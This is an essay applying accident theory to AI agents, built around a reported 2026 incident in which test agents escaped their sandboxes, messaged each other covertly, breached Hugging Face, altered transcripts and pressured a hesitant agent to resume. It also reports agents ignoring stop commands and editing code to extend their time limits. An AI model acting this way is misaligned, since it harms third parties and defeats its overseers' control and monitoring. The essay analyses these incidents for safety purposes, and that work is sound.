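| One part serves several others | Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes | Whether all agents use one model, one set of tools and one password |
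| Indirect information | Nobody can read a model's state directly | Which records to keep, and who reads them |
| Unplanned connections | Agents find new uses for the tools they have | Which tools agents can reach and share |
| Speed | Agents act faster than people can follow | Whether risky steps wait for a person |
| Fixed sequence | Little, because agents can revise a plan | Whether they may revise it without asking |
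| Missing slack | Little | Deadlines, spare copies, and permission to give up |

People who run agents rely on indirect information, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. They read logs and the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. This text is informative, but the model may leave things out of it. Each agent also has only partial information, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists among the reasons that a group can fail in ways its members do not. Updating one agent to a new model version can change how the whole group behaves, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

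Fixed sequence is the part of the theory that fits AI agents least well. Perrow counted the freedom to reorder steps or take another route as loose coupling, and agents have plenty of it. If a step in the hospital's migration fails, an agent can try something else. But an agent that can work around a broken step can also work around a safeguard that blocks its goal, which the stuck valves in Perrow's accidents could not do. An agent's improvisation can therefore spread trouble as well as contain it, so a reviewer cannot treat it simply as slack.

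According to a piece on AIhub, people are responsible for nearly everything in the table. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, its behavior follows from permissions somebody granted, training somebody designed and a deployment somebody approved. On this view, calling the cause "autonomous behavior" hides those decisions. The argument is right about permissions and slack, which are also the easiest features to change. It is less convincing about unplanned connections, because nobody chooses a tool's unforeseen uses.

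### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. It had left off some of the safeguards that its customers get, to measure the models' full ability.

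The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages to all of them. They also reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

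Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw that the agent was supposed to use could not be used. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the task, but some had read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their worry about the scorer. Both accounts rest largely on the agents' chains of thought, and METR found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts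 it examined, though only in small ways.

The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. They could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Several members of OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this coming. The table draws on the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
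| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert that led responders to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared service failing under the agents' activity, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed testing on July 7 |
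| July 19–20 | A further alert, which led to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Maas had worried that people might not recognize a near accident involving AI. In June, OpenAI's responders recognized that something was wrong and identified what the agents were doing, but they do not seem to have recognized it as a near accident.

### A normal accident?

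*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) presents the breach as the kind of failure that complex technology inevitably produces and that society should learn from. It mainly compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program meant to measure the size of the network. A bug made the program copy itself until it had disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first national computer emergency response team, although a wider network of such teams took more than 15 years to build. The essay recommends building the equivalent for AI agents before somebody launches a deliberate attack.

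That may be good advice for after an accident, but it does little to explain why this one happened. The essay does not assess the breach for complexity or coupling, and the worm looks more like a component failure, since one bug did the damage. According to the essay, the public learned the truth weeks later at a conference talk, but OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

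Perrow's first property fits well. One service connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and many of them used the same password by design. Nobody had planned for the service to carry messages. Most of the conditions were also tolerable or even useful alone. Impossible tasks usually waste only computing time, persistence makes agents useful, and agents need software packages. OpenAI calls the combination a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's account of a system accident.

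OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling its accident rare, but the dates suggest it wasn't. Agents in training built a message board in May, and others were using one during a test in June. After staff shut down the service in July, agents built a new one within three days. This recurrence looks more like one of Downer's epistemic accidents than a freak coincidence. The false belief was that agents would work separately if they were in separate sandboxes and had no tools for talking to each other.

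Tight coupling fits parts of the breach. The agents gained administrator-level access about a day after running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. They also put one another under time pressure. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it judged the attack on real systems wrong. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed as if someone with authority had given permission.

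OpenAI's own position was much more loosely coupled. About six weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the attack. Staff who were unsure also had a safe choice, because stopping a test uses time and money but harms nobody. Sailors on an aircraft carrier have a safe choice too, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not. The agents had less of a safe choice than OpenAI's staff. Some withdrew from the attack, and the agents developed words for holding or vetoing an action. But while the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could stop everybody, agents could ignore another agent's request to pause, and in at least one case they did.

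### Normalization of deviance

In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave another explanation for the missed warnings. On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers argued that the seals might fail in the cold, but the burden of proof had shifted to them and managers overruled them. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks safety rules comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest.

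Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are drifting in the same way. They name four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and weakening independent oversight. Structural secrecy means that information doesn't reach the people who could act on it, simply because an organization divides its work. They cite the Hugging Face breach as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. They also apply their idea to Three Mile Island, where workers had got used to handling faults informally, and present this as a complement to Perrow's reading.

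Of the four, structural secrecy has the best support in the OpenAI case. One team knew about the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know what it meant. The decision on June 27 to let the test continue looks like false assurance, but the reason for it is not public, and one decision is too few to show that a norm drifted. There is little public evidence for or against production pressure. METR's inquiry did not cover OpenAI's response, and the company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

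OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine in its inquiry and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. An outside check that depends on the company's invitation is better than none, but it is weaker than the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of air crashes, which Barkett and colleagues hold up as a model.

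Their wider argument has the weakness that Perrow saw in accident investigations, since pressure and optimism are also common in organizations that never have a disaster. They chose three famous disasters because the records were good, and they acknowledge that these cases do not show how often such drift ends in failure.

### An avoidable failure

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people knew the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They agree with Perrow that interactions can cause harm even when every component works as intended, but disagree with him about whether anybody could have foreseen it.

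*Machine Failing* argues that an accident is not normal, however complex and tightly coupled the system, if people understood the cause and had a fix, as they did for the timing fault in the Patriot missile battery. This is a high standard for calling an accident normal, and the OpenAI case meets only part of it. Nobody at the company knew about the particular security flaws that the agents used in July. But staff knew that agents were communicating, and they had a remedy that did not depend on knowing the flaws. OpenAI was already using AI systems to monitor the chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

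Safeguards were switched off to measure the models' full ability. That goal justifies removing the filters that stop a model from attempting an attack, but not leaving out the monitors, which could have raised an alarm without making the agents any weaker. In a test that OpenAI built after the breach, running a model with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that much of the risk came from how the models were deployed.

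The breach was still an interaction failure rather than a component failure, because nobody expected hundreds of separate test runs to pool their work. But people could have prevented it, because the company had noticed the central interaction beforehand. Like Three Mile Island, it falls awkwardly between Perrow's two categories.

A misconfigured test would be a simpler case. If somebody forgot to cut a hacking test off from the internet and an agent broke into a real company's computers, that would be a component failure accident, because the wrong setting is a single fault and an agent in a hacking test is expected to attack whatever it can reach. Checking the settings before each test would be a sensible remedy, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandbox had passed its checks.

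### Would a better AI reviewer have foreseen it?

The breach is also strong evidence that AI systems can find harmful combinations of individually manageable weaknesses, which is what a reviewer of a complex plan has to do. The agents found previously unknown security flaws in the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated, and in the systems Hugging Face was running for the public. They combined these flaws with leaked passwords and ordinary permissions to create routes that, OpenAI warns, people may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

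OpenAI has drawn the same conclusion and now uses its own models to search its critical systems for flaws. It recommends that other organizations do this continually, because several seemingly unrelated changes can add up to a gap over days or weeks. If an interaction cannot be foreseen only because there is too much material to examine, better AI reviewers should make it easier to foresee, so Perrow's argument about numbers should not assume that the limit is what people can read.

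The result may not apply directly to plan review, because the agents' work was closer to testing than to reviewing a design. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that took part spent days trying things on live systems and observing the results. Nobody could safely test a hospital's only copy of its records this way.

An attacker also needs to find only one dangerous combination of steps, while a reviewer has to find them all. Suppose a plan contains 20 such combinations and a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the chance of finding each is 99 percent, the chance of finding all 20 is about 82 percent. An attacker with either level of skill would almost certainly find at least one. The same progress that improves reviewers also lets planners write longer plans. A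 400-step plan has over a thousand times as many triples of steps as a 40-step plan, so a reviewer that is a hundred times faster would still fall behind.

Monitoring during the run is a partial answer. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this behavior after studying the incident, so they had the advantage of hindsight that Perrow complained about. It would be useful to know how many false alarms the same monitors raise in an ordinary week. METR's investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable", because more than a thousand very long transcripts were too much for three people.

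One way to cope with unreliable reviewers is to make their findings easy to check. In the pipeline that Ma and colleagues built, an AI auditor reads the record of a run and reports where the run broke a company rule, how the failure developed and which steps prove it. A program confirms that the cited steps exist, and a separate assessment decides whether they support the claim. The pipeline keeps findings with weaker evidence as leads. A second AI agent then repairs the workflow, a third reviews the repair, and the workflow runs again. Because the auditor needs a record of a past run, it suits plans that can be rehearsed better than plans that will run only once.

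Plans written by AI systems raise a further difficulty that reactor inspectors never had. The agents at OpenAI expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they did a lot of research into altering the transcripts. A reviewer who approves plans is in much the same position as that scorer. If training rewards a planner for getting plans approved, the planner may learn to write plans that look safe, and a reviewer who catches more may partly teach it to hide things better. How often this happens with plans is unknown.

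Greater ability does not help with the other kind of unforeseeability, in which a necessary fact is missing. The agents had read the paper and the public code, and their inference about the scorer was reasonable on that basis. But OpenAI's scorer differed from the published one, and they had read nothing that indicated this, so hundreds of agents working together shared the same mistake. More agents or better reasoning about the same documents would have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence. Someone who could open OpenAI's scoring code would have found the mistake in minutes.

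## What does each theory tell someone who must approve an AI planner's plan?

The person who approves a plan has to decide before any of its steps has run. Normal accident theory and the research on high-reliability organizations lead to different advice for that person. The example plan below shows where the advice differs, and all its numbers are illustrative.

A group of four hospitals orders its medication through one computer system. Doctors enter prescriptions, the system checks them for allergies and dangerous combinations, pharmacists fill them, and nurses see on a screen which patient needs which dose and when. The group wants to leave the data center where the system runs, and an AI planner proposes moving the system to a new one in 40 steps, which AI agents will carry out between Friday at 8 p.m. and Monday at 6 a.m. In the first 21 steps, the agents copy the data, create staff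 accounts and test connections. In step 22, they convert the live list of prescriptions to a format that the old system cannot read, after which the move cannot be reversed. In the last 18 steps, they reconnect the pharmacies, the laboratories and the drug cabinets on the wards, and shut the old system down.

Two engineers and an AI reviewer have found nothing wrong with the plan, and a rehearsal with copied data went smoothly. The group's medical director has to approve or reject it.

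### Scoring the plan on Perrow's features

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists eight signs of interactive complexity and six of tight coupling. The table takes them in that order.

| Perrow's feature | The weekend plan | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | All 40 steps act on one database | Yes |
| Common connections | Every agent uses the same login and network link | Yes |
| Interconnected subsystems | Allergy checks, pharmacies and wards read one prescription list | Yes |
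| Limited substitutions | Only three engineers know the old system | Yes |
| Feedback loops | Agents retry failed steps, which can slow other steps | Partly |
| Interacting controls | Agents, engineers and the software's maker can all change settings | Yes |
| Indirect information | Staff see the agents' progress reports instead of the prescriptions | Yes |
| Limited understanding | Nobody has moved this system before | Yes |
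| No delays possible | Any step up to step 22 can wait | After step 22 |
| Fixed order | Agents can rearrange only the early steps | After step 22 |
| One way to reach the goal | The old system cannot read the converted list | After step 22 |
| Little slack | The schedule has four spare hours | Yes |
| Only planned buffers | Wards could fall back on paper charts | Partly |
| Only planned substitutes | The group has no spare servers | Yes |

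The plan is complex throughout, but its coupling tightens at step 22. Before that step, an engineer who notices something odd can stop the work until next month. After it, four hospitals depend on the agents finishing. A single score for the whole plan would average the loosely coupled first half with the tightly coupled second half, so the director should score the most tightly coupled part. Two people might rate some rows differently, as analysts did with the Snorre A platform, but anyone can check whether step 22 can be undone.

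The row about paper charts matters more than it seems. Perrow ended his entry by calling for more study of the workarounds that operators, and even customers, discover for themselves. In a hospital, these would depend on people such as a nurse who remembers how to keep a paper chart and a pharmacist who answers the telephone. Suppose they could manage for about four hours before wrong or missed doses did serious harm. The planner can't work out that figure from the system's documentation, so the director has to get it from the wards.

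### Refusing a plan that passed review

The weekend plan probably has less potential for catastrophe than the technologies Perrow recommended abandoning, though a day without medication orders in four hospitals might injure dozens of patients and kill some. For lesser dangers, he still recommended making operations smaller and making owners bear the cost of their accidents. He named hospital procedures, medical equipment and software failures as possible additions to his list of risky systems. He also thought risks to users and bystanders were less acceptable than risks to operators. In this plan, the group saves money on a data center while its patients carry most of the risk.

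By his argument, the director should refuse a plan or send it back for redesign if its worst outcome would be very bad and an unforeseen fault could lead to it before anyone could stop it. This holds even if the review finds no problems.

This sounds unfair to the reviewers, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose that one in five such plans contains a harmful interaction, and that a review finds it nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 plans, 800 are sound and 20 have a flaw that gets past the review. The chance that a plan with a clean review is flawed is therefore

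20 / (800 + 20) ≈ 2.4%

The review has cut the risk by a factor of eight. If the reviewers share blind spots and find only half of the flaws, the remaining risk is 11 percent. In either case, a surviving flaw does as much damage as it would have done without review, and in this plan it would reach all four hospitals with no way to reverse it. A redesign can reduce that damage without anyone having to identify the flaw first.

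The director would take the rule too far by concluding that review is pointless. Most mistakes in a plan are ordinary, and reviewers catch many of them with little effort. If staff can undo a plan's steps, a review that finds no problems is a good reason to approve it.

### One hospital at a time

The director sends the plan back, and the planner writes a second version. In it, the smallest hospital moves first, on a Tuesday morning, when the most experienced staff are at work. The new system takes over that hospital's orders and copies every change back to the old system within a minute. If something looks wrong, the wards return to their old screens. The next hospital moves two weeks later. Nobody converts or deletes the old list until all four hospitals have used the new system for three months.

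The worst outcome is now a few bad hours at one hospital. The change also gives reviewers less to examine. Suppose the new plan also has 40 steps, ten for each hospital. Ten steps form 45 pairs, so the four blocks contain 180 pairs, compared with 780 in the whole plan. The number of triples falls from 9,880 to 480.

These savings hold only if the blocks are independent. All four hospitals might use the same drug catalog, for example. If agents update it while moving the second hospital, they also change what doctors see at the first. If three steps in each block use the catalog, 54 pairs of steps from different blocks can affect each other, and the reviewers have 234 pairs to check. If every step uses the same login, as many agents did at OpenAI, an expired password can halt any of them, and the reviewers have to check all 780 pairs for that kind of failure.

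Reviewers of a staged plan should therefore first list what the blocks share. That list is much shorter than the list of pairs, and the group can often remove items from it. For example, the group can freeze the drug catalog for six weeks and give the agents a separate login for each hospital. The two-week gaps also help, because a slow fault at one hospital has time to appear before the next hospital moves.

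The redesign adds its own hazards. Copying orders back can fail, and if doctors could enter prescriptions in both systems, a nurse might see the same dose twice and give it twice. The simplest protection is to let only one system accept orders for a given hospital and make the other a read-only copy. A less obvious problem is that for six weeks, some patients will transfer from a hospital on the new system to one on the old, which would rarely happen if every hospital switched in one weekend. The group would have to send a printed medication list with each of them. Staging the switch replaces a short period of great danger with a longer period of small inconveniences, some of which could hurt someone.

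A failure in hospital software shows why a first site is worth having. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. In testing, its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are often used to treat sepsis. A prediction that depends on treatment having started comes too late to be useful, and this flaw was hard to see until doctors tried to rely on the tool.

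Experienced software developers have arrived at something like decoupling on their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. To keep AI agents' work checkable, the developers split large tasks into pieces that had few side effects and could be tested separately. Some found that correcting an agent in the middle of a task was inefficient and unreliable, so they stopped it and began again with better instructions. That is sensible when the work can be restarted, as each hospital's block can be in the redesigned move. In the weekend plan, nothing after step 22 can be restarted.

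### People who can see the move and stop it

The Berkeley researchers did not write rules for approving plans, but their findings on aircraft carriers suggest that the director should approve a plan only if named people understand the operation, can see its current state, and have the authority and time to stop it. Passi and Singh (2026) reached nearly the same conditions in *The Oversight Fallacy*. For the research institute Data & Society, they studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. They concluded that people can oversee an agent only if they know enough about it, can observe enough of what it does, have real control over it, and can intervene in time. Companies tend to provide a pause button but neglect the knowledge and observation people need to decide when to press it.

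Two of their cases show how work can look right but be wrong. In one, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. In the other, a program labeled each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. One programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce plausible graphs.

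A similar error could easily happen in a hospital. If the new servers are set to a different time zone, every dose moves by an hour. The number of prescriptions on each ward and the number of doses per day would still match. A pharmacist who compared the doses due at 8 a.m. on the old and new screens would see the problem immediately. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on a similar check. Before trusting the labels, he looked at whether the left and right legs moved in opposition, as they do when a fly walks.

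Choosing such signs in advance is more useful than giving people everything. In a study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Agents moving a hospital system would produce far more. The laboratory researchers examined the agents' work after each run, so their cases show that experts can find such errors when they have time, but provide less evidence about whether people can catch them while agents are still working.

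Stopping an agent can also be harder than it looks. Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her permission. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. It kept going despite repeated stop commands from her phone, until she ended the program by hand. Passi and Singh mention a system for automating research that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. The hospital's stop switch should therefore work without the agents' cooperation, for example by canceling their login. Engineers should also enforce the deadlines somewhere the agents cannot edit.

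Even an off switch that always worked would help little in the second half of the weekend. Halting flights was safe on a carrier, but an engineer who stops the agents at step 30 leaves four hospitals with half of their pharmacies connected and no old system to return to.

### Whether there is time to intervene

The two kinds of advice meet in the question of time. Let d be the time it takes somebody to notice a fault, c the time to decide what to do, u the time to undo the step, and h the time before patients come to serious harm. People can prevent the harm only if

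d + c + u < h

Here h is the four hours the wards could manage. If undoing the conversion means rebuilding the old list from a backup and re-entering the weekend's prescriptions by hand, u might be 20 hours. In the redesigned plan, u might be 15 minutes, the time it takes to return to the old screens.

| | Notice | Decide | Undo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend plan, ordinary crew | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 hours | 21.5 hours |
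| Weekend plan, superb crew | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 hours | 20.25 hours |
| One hospital at a time, ordinary crew | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.75 hours |
| One hospital at a time, nobody watching | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 24.75 hours |

Even the best crew could not rescue the weekend plan, because attention shortens only the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Perrow's remedy shortens the time it takes to undo the plan's actions, but it fails in the last row, where they can still be undone but nobody knows they need to be. A silent fault such as the shifted doses could easily go unnoticed for a day.

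Aviation incidents show in more detail how noticing and deciding go wrong. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, reports a re-analysis of 18 incidents and accidents involving cockpit automation. Crews were sometimes unsure whether they or the automation controlled a function. Some automated systems changed settings without making it clear. Others compensated for one another's faults until the aircraft was hard to recover, then handed control back late and abruptly. Some hidden links made backups fail together. But the crews also played a central role in putting things right. The researchers studied only flights where something had gone wrong, so they could not say how often the same confusions cause no harm.

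Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, also warns about literal-minded agents, which act correctly for a situation that no longer exists. If a burst pipe closed a ward on Saturday and its patients moved to another floor, agents working from Friday's bed list would send the right drugs to an empty ward. He recommends that people be able to see what automated agents are about to do, but notes that no general tools for this exist yet. The director could still ask for a simple list of the next few steps and their times. Woods also recommends adapting before spare capacity runs out. The weekend plan has four spare hours, so the director could require the agents to stop before step 22 if they have used three of those hours. Woods would also test how well people and machines recover after a disruption. The group's engineers could cut the network halfway through a rehearsal and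 see whether they and the agents can resume.

Standard risk assessments tend to leave these matters out. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, point out that the usual formula lists accident scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, and gives more weight to component failures than to interaction failures. They propose multiplying the result by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects the clarity of the AI system, the competence of its operators and the safety culture of the organization. The idea is sound, but they do not specify how to calculate the number. The ceiling of 2 also seems too low, because in the table above an inattentive organization turns a delay of under two hours into one of more than a day.

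### What people do when a system asks for their approval

The high-reliability advice relies on people paying attention at the right moment, and the figures suggest they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command or take a similar action. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But when the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

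An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, so having a person review what it let through would have added almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures to promote the checker, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment. Even so, the drop over a session is worrying for a job that lasts 58 hours. The results also concern commands that are dangerous by themselves. In an interaction failure each command looks harmless, so a person or program that judges commands one at a time has little reason to block any of them.

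When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Some will have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, so this does not measure how many dangers they spotted. But it suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Letting an agent run and interrupting it when necessary is reasonable while stopping it still loses little.

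The Singapore document recommends that agents pause before consequential actions, present structured information to a person, and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also favors a check before each consequential step, along with reviews of complete units of work. In the redesigned move, the reviewer would make four decisions, one before each hospital, instead of 40.

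Huang argues that people approve operations one at a time while the harm lies in the outcome, so a record can show "forty-seven green lights" without showing where they lead. The director could instead approve the outcome that every active prescription appears exactly once in the new system, with the same patient, drug, dose and time. A program can check this after each hospital moves. It would catch a lost order, a doubled order or the one-hour shift, whatever combination of steps caused it. It would miss an allergy check that had stopped working, because the specified outcome doesn't include allergy checks. Specifying outcomes therefore has the same limit as listing test conditions, although a hospital can usually name the outcomes it cares about more easily than the ways a plan could fail to achieve them.

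Approving the plan is an even weaker safeguard if the agents depart from it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often judged finished work by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. The group would need a record of what the agents did that the agents cannot alter, and somebody to compare it with the plan.

Asking the people on duty whether they feel in control will not reveal much. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Planting a fault, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is more informative. During a rehearsal, an engineer could delete one prescription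 from the new system and time how long it takes somebody to notice. The result is an estimate of d, the quantity the director knows least about. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests can turn into surveillance of workers, so the group should use them to improve the screens and shifts and keep them out of staff appraisals.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills that oversight requires. The evidence for lasting harm is still early, but fatigue over a single weekend is already well understood. If two of the three engineers who know the old system must always be on duty, each works almost 39 hours between Friday night and Monday morning. Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts, breaks, and keeping the approver separate from anyone who benefits from approval. Perrow's example of what happens without that separation is a large reinsurance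 company that was earning more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up risky buildings. The fires and explosions that followed cost the company less than it had gained.

### The price of redesign and of refusal

The hospital group's redesign would require it to run two systems for more than four months, pay rent on two data centers, and keep the three engineers from other work. Gradual expansion can also be very slow. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, self-driving cars have taken two decades partly because safety limited how much developers could expand testing from one round to the next. The essay treats such slowness as normal for dangerous work, but it also accepts as credible the concern that strict rules could lead to "runaway bureaucracy."

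Refusal can hurt people too. The group presumably has a reason to leave its old data center. If the old servers have a 2 percent chance each month of a failure as bad as a ruined weekend, waiting three months to prepare a better plan carries a risk of

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

which is more than the 2.4 percent that remained after the clean review. Waiting six months raises it to 11 percent. On these figures, a director who refuses the weekend plan and does nothing else has made patients less safe. The balance tips the other way if the old servers fail less than about 0.8 percent of the time each month, if a failure there would be easier to repair, or if the group buys spare servers to cover the wait. Before refusing, the director should therefore ask for the old system's failure record. Someone who presents a single plan for approval will often leave out the risks of standing still, or exaggerate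 them to hurry the decision.

The harms of refusing are also harder to see. An inquiry into a failed plan will find the director's signature on the approval, but if the old servers fail during a delay the director ordered, the inquiry may blame the servers. Perrow's rule appeals to cautious people partly for this reason, and a fair approver has to correct for that.

### Practice that nobody has

The high-reliability advice is weak here because it came from crews with long practice on equipment they knew thoroughly. The hospital group has never moved its medication system, the new software is unfamiliar, and the agents doing the work may be a version released last month. Naming three responsible engineers does not give them the experience that made the carrier crews reliable. Passi and Singh make the related point that a person with formal responsibility but no real control ends up taking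 the blame for failures others caused.

Organizations that lack experience are good at hiding this from themselves. Perrow's entry describes the sociologist Lee Clarke's work on "fantasy documents", the plans that organizations write to justify risky activities nobody has carried out. His examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown and protecting sensitive waterways from a massive oil spill. Such plans extrapolate from minor incidents and rely on unrealistic assumptions, but regulators and the public accept them. An AI planner could write a fluent recovery plan for the weekend in seconds. The director can guard against approving a fantasy document by asking when somebody last carried out the recovery plan, on what system, and how long it took.

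Staging gives the crew some of the practice it lacks. It will have made the move three times before it reaches the fourth hospital, and it can practice going back to the old screens at the first hospital while they are still running. Perrow's remedy therefore creates some of the conditions that the high-reliability advice assumes. But three successes are weak evidence that the next move will go well, and they can make the crew careless just before the largest one. The fourth hospital may also differ from the others. If it treats children, its doctors calculate doses by body weight, which the first three moves may never have tested. The group should move its most unusual hospital early, once the crew has learned the basics but before it relaxes.

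Both views therefore lead the director to reject the weekend plan. Perrow would object to its structure, and a careful reader of the Berkeley research would object that nobody has practiced it or could safely stop it after step 22. The two views would lead to different decisions about a plan that also couldn't be safely stopped partway but that an expert crew had carried out hundreds of times. The Berkeley findings would support approving it with that crew, while Perrow would still ask what happens when something new goes wrong. The table lists the questions that follow from each view.

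| | Questions from Perrow's theory | Questions from high-reliability research | What both would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Which steps can nobody undo? What do the supposedly separate parts share? | Which signs would show that a step had gone wrong? Have people rehearsed stopping and resuming? | A way back that somebody has actually used |
| The organization | Who gains if the plan goes ahead, and who pays if it fails? | Who is on duty, what do they understand, and can they stop the work without asking? | People who can refuse or stop the work without being punished for it |
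| The consequences | How bad could it get, and how many people could one fault reach? What would refusal cost? | How soon would staff notice, and could they recover before anyone was hurt? | More time before serious harm than staff need to notice, decide and undo |
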